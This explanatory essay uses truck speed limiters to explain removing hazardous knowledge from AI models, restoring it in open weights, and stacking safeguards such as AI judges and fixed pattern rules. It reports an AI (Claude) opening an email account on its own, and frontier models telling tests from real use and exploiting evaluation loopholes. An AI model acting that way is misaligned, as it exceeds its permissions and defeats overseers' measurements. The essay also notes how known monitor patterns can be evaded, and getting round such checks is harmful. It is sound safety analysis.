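Remaining danger is much harder to measure in a model than in a truck, whose speed a police officer can check from outside with a speed gun, without the owner's help. Lee and colleagues applied RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations, to their 14-billion-weight model, and its score on hazardous multiple-choice questions fell to 22.9 percent, slightly below chance. But when they removed the answer options and let the model write freely on 142 questions whose correct answers would have practical use for an attacker, 38.7 percent of its replies still contained details such as procedures, quantities or materials, compared with 88.7 percent for the original model.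 AI judges assessed the replies, one vote out of three was enough to count a reply as containing such details, and many of the details may have been wrong. Even so, a developer who looked only at the multiple-choice score would have concluded that no hazardous knowledge was left.

How easily someone can restore a capability depends on who they are. A self-employed trucker holds the password to his own limiter, while a Virginia offender has no password and risks jail for tampering. For someone restoring a capability to a filtered open-weight model, computing costs of up to $80 are hardly an obstacle. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make restoration harder by filtering medical text out of the training data and also running some pretraining steps in reverse, so that the model became worse at predicting medical text. For a model with one billion weights, an attacker then needed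 over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as after filtering alone.

This is a large improvement, and stronger suppression removed relatively less of the larger models' other knowledge. Nobody has tested whether the same factor applies to the protein models. If it did, an $80 attack would cost about $1,600, which might deter a curious amateur but not an organised group.

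The number of legitimate users also varies widely. Virginia's device affects only convicted reckless drivers, while the proposed American truck rule would also have slowed truckers who could lawfully go faster. In AI, removing knowledge of computer attacks would more clearly harm legitimate users than removing knowledge of bioweapons, because defenders need most of what attackers know. But much biology research is dual-use, and *BioTIER* recommends keeping much of it available to legitimate scientists through access-controlled models.

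A developer can ease this problem by making two models. Rathi and Radford suggest a filtered version for the public and a complete one for trusted users. The developer could make the complete version by adding the missing subject to the filtered one, instead of training it from scratch. Maiwald and colleagues point to a training method that can produce both versions. But the complete model still has the dangerous capability, so its safety depends on vetting users and preventing theft of the weights.

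### A break-even calculation

Even a feasible removal may cost more than it saves. Let *N* be the number of attempts at misuse and *h* the average harm of a successful one. Let *r* be the share of attempts that succeed against a restriction, and *m* the share that succeed after removal. Removal is the better choice if

$$N h\,(r - m) > V$$

where *V* is the extra value it destroys. A restriction also destroys value, for instance by refusing honest chemists, so *V* counts only what removal costs beyond that.

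Suppose there are 1,000 attempts at misuse, each success does 100 units of harm, and 2 percent of attempts succeed under restriction compared with 0.5 percent under removal. Then 20 attempts succeed under restriction and 5 under removal, so removal prevents 15 × 100 = 1,500 more units of harm. If 10,000 legitimate users would each lose 0.1 units of value from removal, the total loss is 1,000 units and removal is worthwhile. If they would each lose 0.2 units, removal is not worthwhile because the total loss is 2,000 units.

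The answer is very sensitive to both the quality of the filter and *h*. If a better filter lowers *r* from 2 to 0.6 percent, removal prevents only 100 units. If a more capable model does ten times as much harm per success, removal prevents 15,000 units at the original rates. Developers can estimate *r* by paying people to attack the system, but nobody has a good way to measure *h* for an event that hasn't happened.

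The harm counted should also include only what the model adds, which the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls marginal risk. A model adds very little if it repeats what people can already get easily elsewhere. If three free models already have a skill, a developer who removes it from another model will frustrate users and prevent almost no harm.

### When the weights are public

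Publishing the weights changes both success rates. An attacker can strip out the refusals and switch off the filter, so *r* might rise to 90 percent. Some attackers will also manage to restore a removed capability, so *m* might rise to 30 percent. With the same 1,000 attempts and 100 units of harm, removal now prevents

$$1{,}000 \times 100 \times (0.9 - 0.3) = 60{,}000$$

units, 40 times as much as before. Removal fails far more often than it did on the hosted model, but restriction has almost stopped working.

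This assumes that every attacker has to restore the capability themselves. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* distinguishes four kinds of actor, from ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools to groups with resources comparable to the developer's. It points out that a more skilled team can alter the model and publish the result, so ordinary users don't have to do the difficult work. After that, *m* is about as high as *r*, and removal prevents nothing further.

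Somebody will probably do it. If 1,000 people each have an independent 0.5 percent chance of restoring the capability and sharing it, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.995^{1000} \approx 0.993$$

The benefit of removal then depends on how long a restored copy takes to spread. If a tenth of the attempts happen before it does, removal prevents a tenth of the 60,000 units, or 6,000. For open weights it therefore makes sense to treat removal as a delay, which is valuable if defenders use the time to repair software or improve screening of DNA orders.

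A developer can't take the weights back if the delay turns out shorter than expected, but it can at least look for problems before releasing them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of GLM-5.3, whose developer first let vetted security partners test it in controlled settings, then widened access through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing the safety evaluations.

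### Where trucks are a poor guide

A limiter set to 105 km/h blocks every higher speed because speeds fall on a single scale. Knowledge isn't ordered this way, so removing one method of making a poison leaves the others in place. Barez and colleagues suggest that a model that loses a familiar method could turn to one that is harder to detect, though they offer no experiment to support this.

The consequences of tampering also spread differently. If 10 percent of truck owners raise their limits, the other 90 percent of trucks remain limited, but one person who restores an AI model can give it to everybody. For hosted models the difference favours the defender, because a provider can repair its filter for all users at once, while Ontario has to check trucks one at a time. A repair to an open-weight model reaches only the people who choose to install it.

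A truck also doesn't plan. If it is blocked from reaching 120 km/h, it won't look for another way, whereas Claude, without an email account, found a provider and opened one. The driver does the planning, and a fine can deter the driver. A truck can't tell an inspection from an ordinary journey, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Even an accurate test may therefore measure behaviour that occurs only in tests.

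The lessons from the roads that apply best to AI are about how people behave. Owners undo limits that cost them money, people with good reasons to exceed a limit resent it if it allows no exceptions, and inspectors miss whatever their instruments don't measure.

### Does a model need to know about danger to avoid it?

A model that knows nothing about a danger might fail to recognise it. Barez and colleagues give the example of computer security, where a model without a detailed understanding of software flaws may not notice similar flaws in a new setting. If so, removing that knowledge would hurt anyone who uses the model to write or check a program, even if they don't think of themselves as defenders.

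Lee and colleagues make the strongest experimental case for keeping the knowledge. They trained models further on biology papers, with a marker in front of each hazardous sentence. They then trained the models to answer a hazardous question when the marker was there and to refuse the same question when it wasn't. The provider's software never adds the marker in ordinary use, so the model refuses hazardous questions.

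The 14-billion-weight version refused 33 of 166 ordinary virology questions, while a model trained only to refuse hazardous questions refused 97. Lee and colleagues also varied the share of marked training answers that were correct, from 30 to 100 percent. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing dangerous questions without refusing harmless ones, although the relationship was only moderate (a rank correlation of 0.54, where 1 is perfect).

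Rathi and Radford's results seem to conflict with this, since blanking out medical words made their model better at refusing health questions. The filtered models' activations could also be used to separate medical words from others almost as well as those of unfiltered models, and the gap shrank as the models grew. Rathi and Radford think such a model learns to tell familiar from unfamiliar material, which is much easier than judging whether a request is harmful.

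The same explanation predicts that filtered models should struggle to draw distinctions within the removed subject, and they did struggle when asked to tell neurology from infectious disease, both of them medical. Ignorance is therefore enough for a model to refuse a whole subject, but drawing a line within the subject seems to take knowledge. Separating bioweapons from vaccine research requires such a line. A developer who removes too little knowledge leaves the danger in, while one who removes enough may get a model that also refuses to help vaccine researchers.

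The case for keeping the knowledge is much weaker for models with open weights. Lee and colleagues designed their method only for hosted models, and someone with the weights could presumably add the marker themselves.

Defenders have their own reasons to want open models that keep these skills. They can run such a model on their own computers, adapt it, and use it to find flaws or respond to a break-in without depending on a few companies. Removing the skills takes them from attackers too, but it may not affect both sides equally. A criminal can download a restored copy from anywhere, while a hospital's security team probably won't be allowed to use one. If the skills are easy to restore, removing them could hurt defenders more than attackers.

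*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes deliberately giving defenders better access. Its ideas include filters that let authorised users through, and general-purpose models restricted to particular defensive tasks. Restricting the models would also limit what a dishonest member of the programme could do with them in other fields, such as weapons design. Both ideas need more research, and neither would help a defender who can't get approval.

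### Layers that fail together

Since every limit fails sometimes, developers combine several. Dung and Mai (2025) calculate in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. If they always failed in the same cases, they would fail together 10 percent of the time, and ten safeguards would protect no better than one.

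Real safeguards lie somewhere in between. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured where, using 1,119 sample actions by AI agents, of which a safe system should have blocked 560. Some of the safeguards were AI judges that read each action, and one was a fixed set of 174 text patterns. These are the shares of the 560 that got past each pair:

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
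|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers:

$$n = \frac{\ln P}{\ln g}$$

*P* is the share that both miss, and *g* is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. The two judges together count as about 1.3 layers, and the rules with one judge count as about 2.1. Some of the judges' shared misses may be due to certain actions being hard for anyone to assess.

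Nobody was trying to beat these safeguards, so the figures are too optimistic for a real attack. Someone who knows the 174 patterns can write a command that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9 percent of the dangerous actions in a set from fields they weren't written for. Yang also found that a safeguard's own accuracy is a poor guide to what it adds. Extra rules for cloud computing made the fixed layer more accurate but caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed.

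Roadside checks on trucks work the same way. An inspector using a plug-in reader learns more by adding a speed gun than by checking the speedometer, because a wrong tire size can make both the reader and the speedometer inaccurate.

Dung and Mai examined whether methods of training AI to behave well share weaknesses. They concluded that the cheap, common methods, such as training on ratings from people or another AI, share nearly all the weaknesses on their list because these methods adjust similar pretrained models in similar ways. Their analysis is theoretical and, as they say, exploratory, but it suggests that a second round of refusal training adds less protection than a different kind of safeguard.

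Data filtering and circuit breaking are different kinds of safeguard. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, combining them helped until an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the missing document. An attacker can't fine-tune a hosted model if the provider doesn't allow it, so the combination should be worth more to a provider that keeps its weights private than to one that publishes them.

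Each layer also reduces a model's useful performance. If three layers each reduce it by 3 percent, about 91 percent remains, and Barez and colleagues warn that the losses from combined safety techniques can compound. A layer that fails together with the others still causes the full 3 percent loss.
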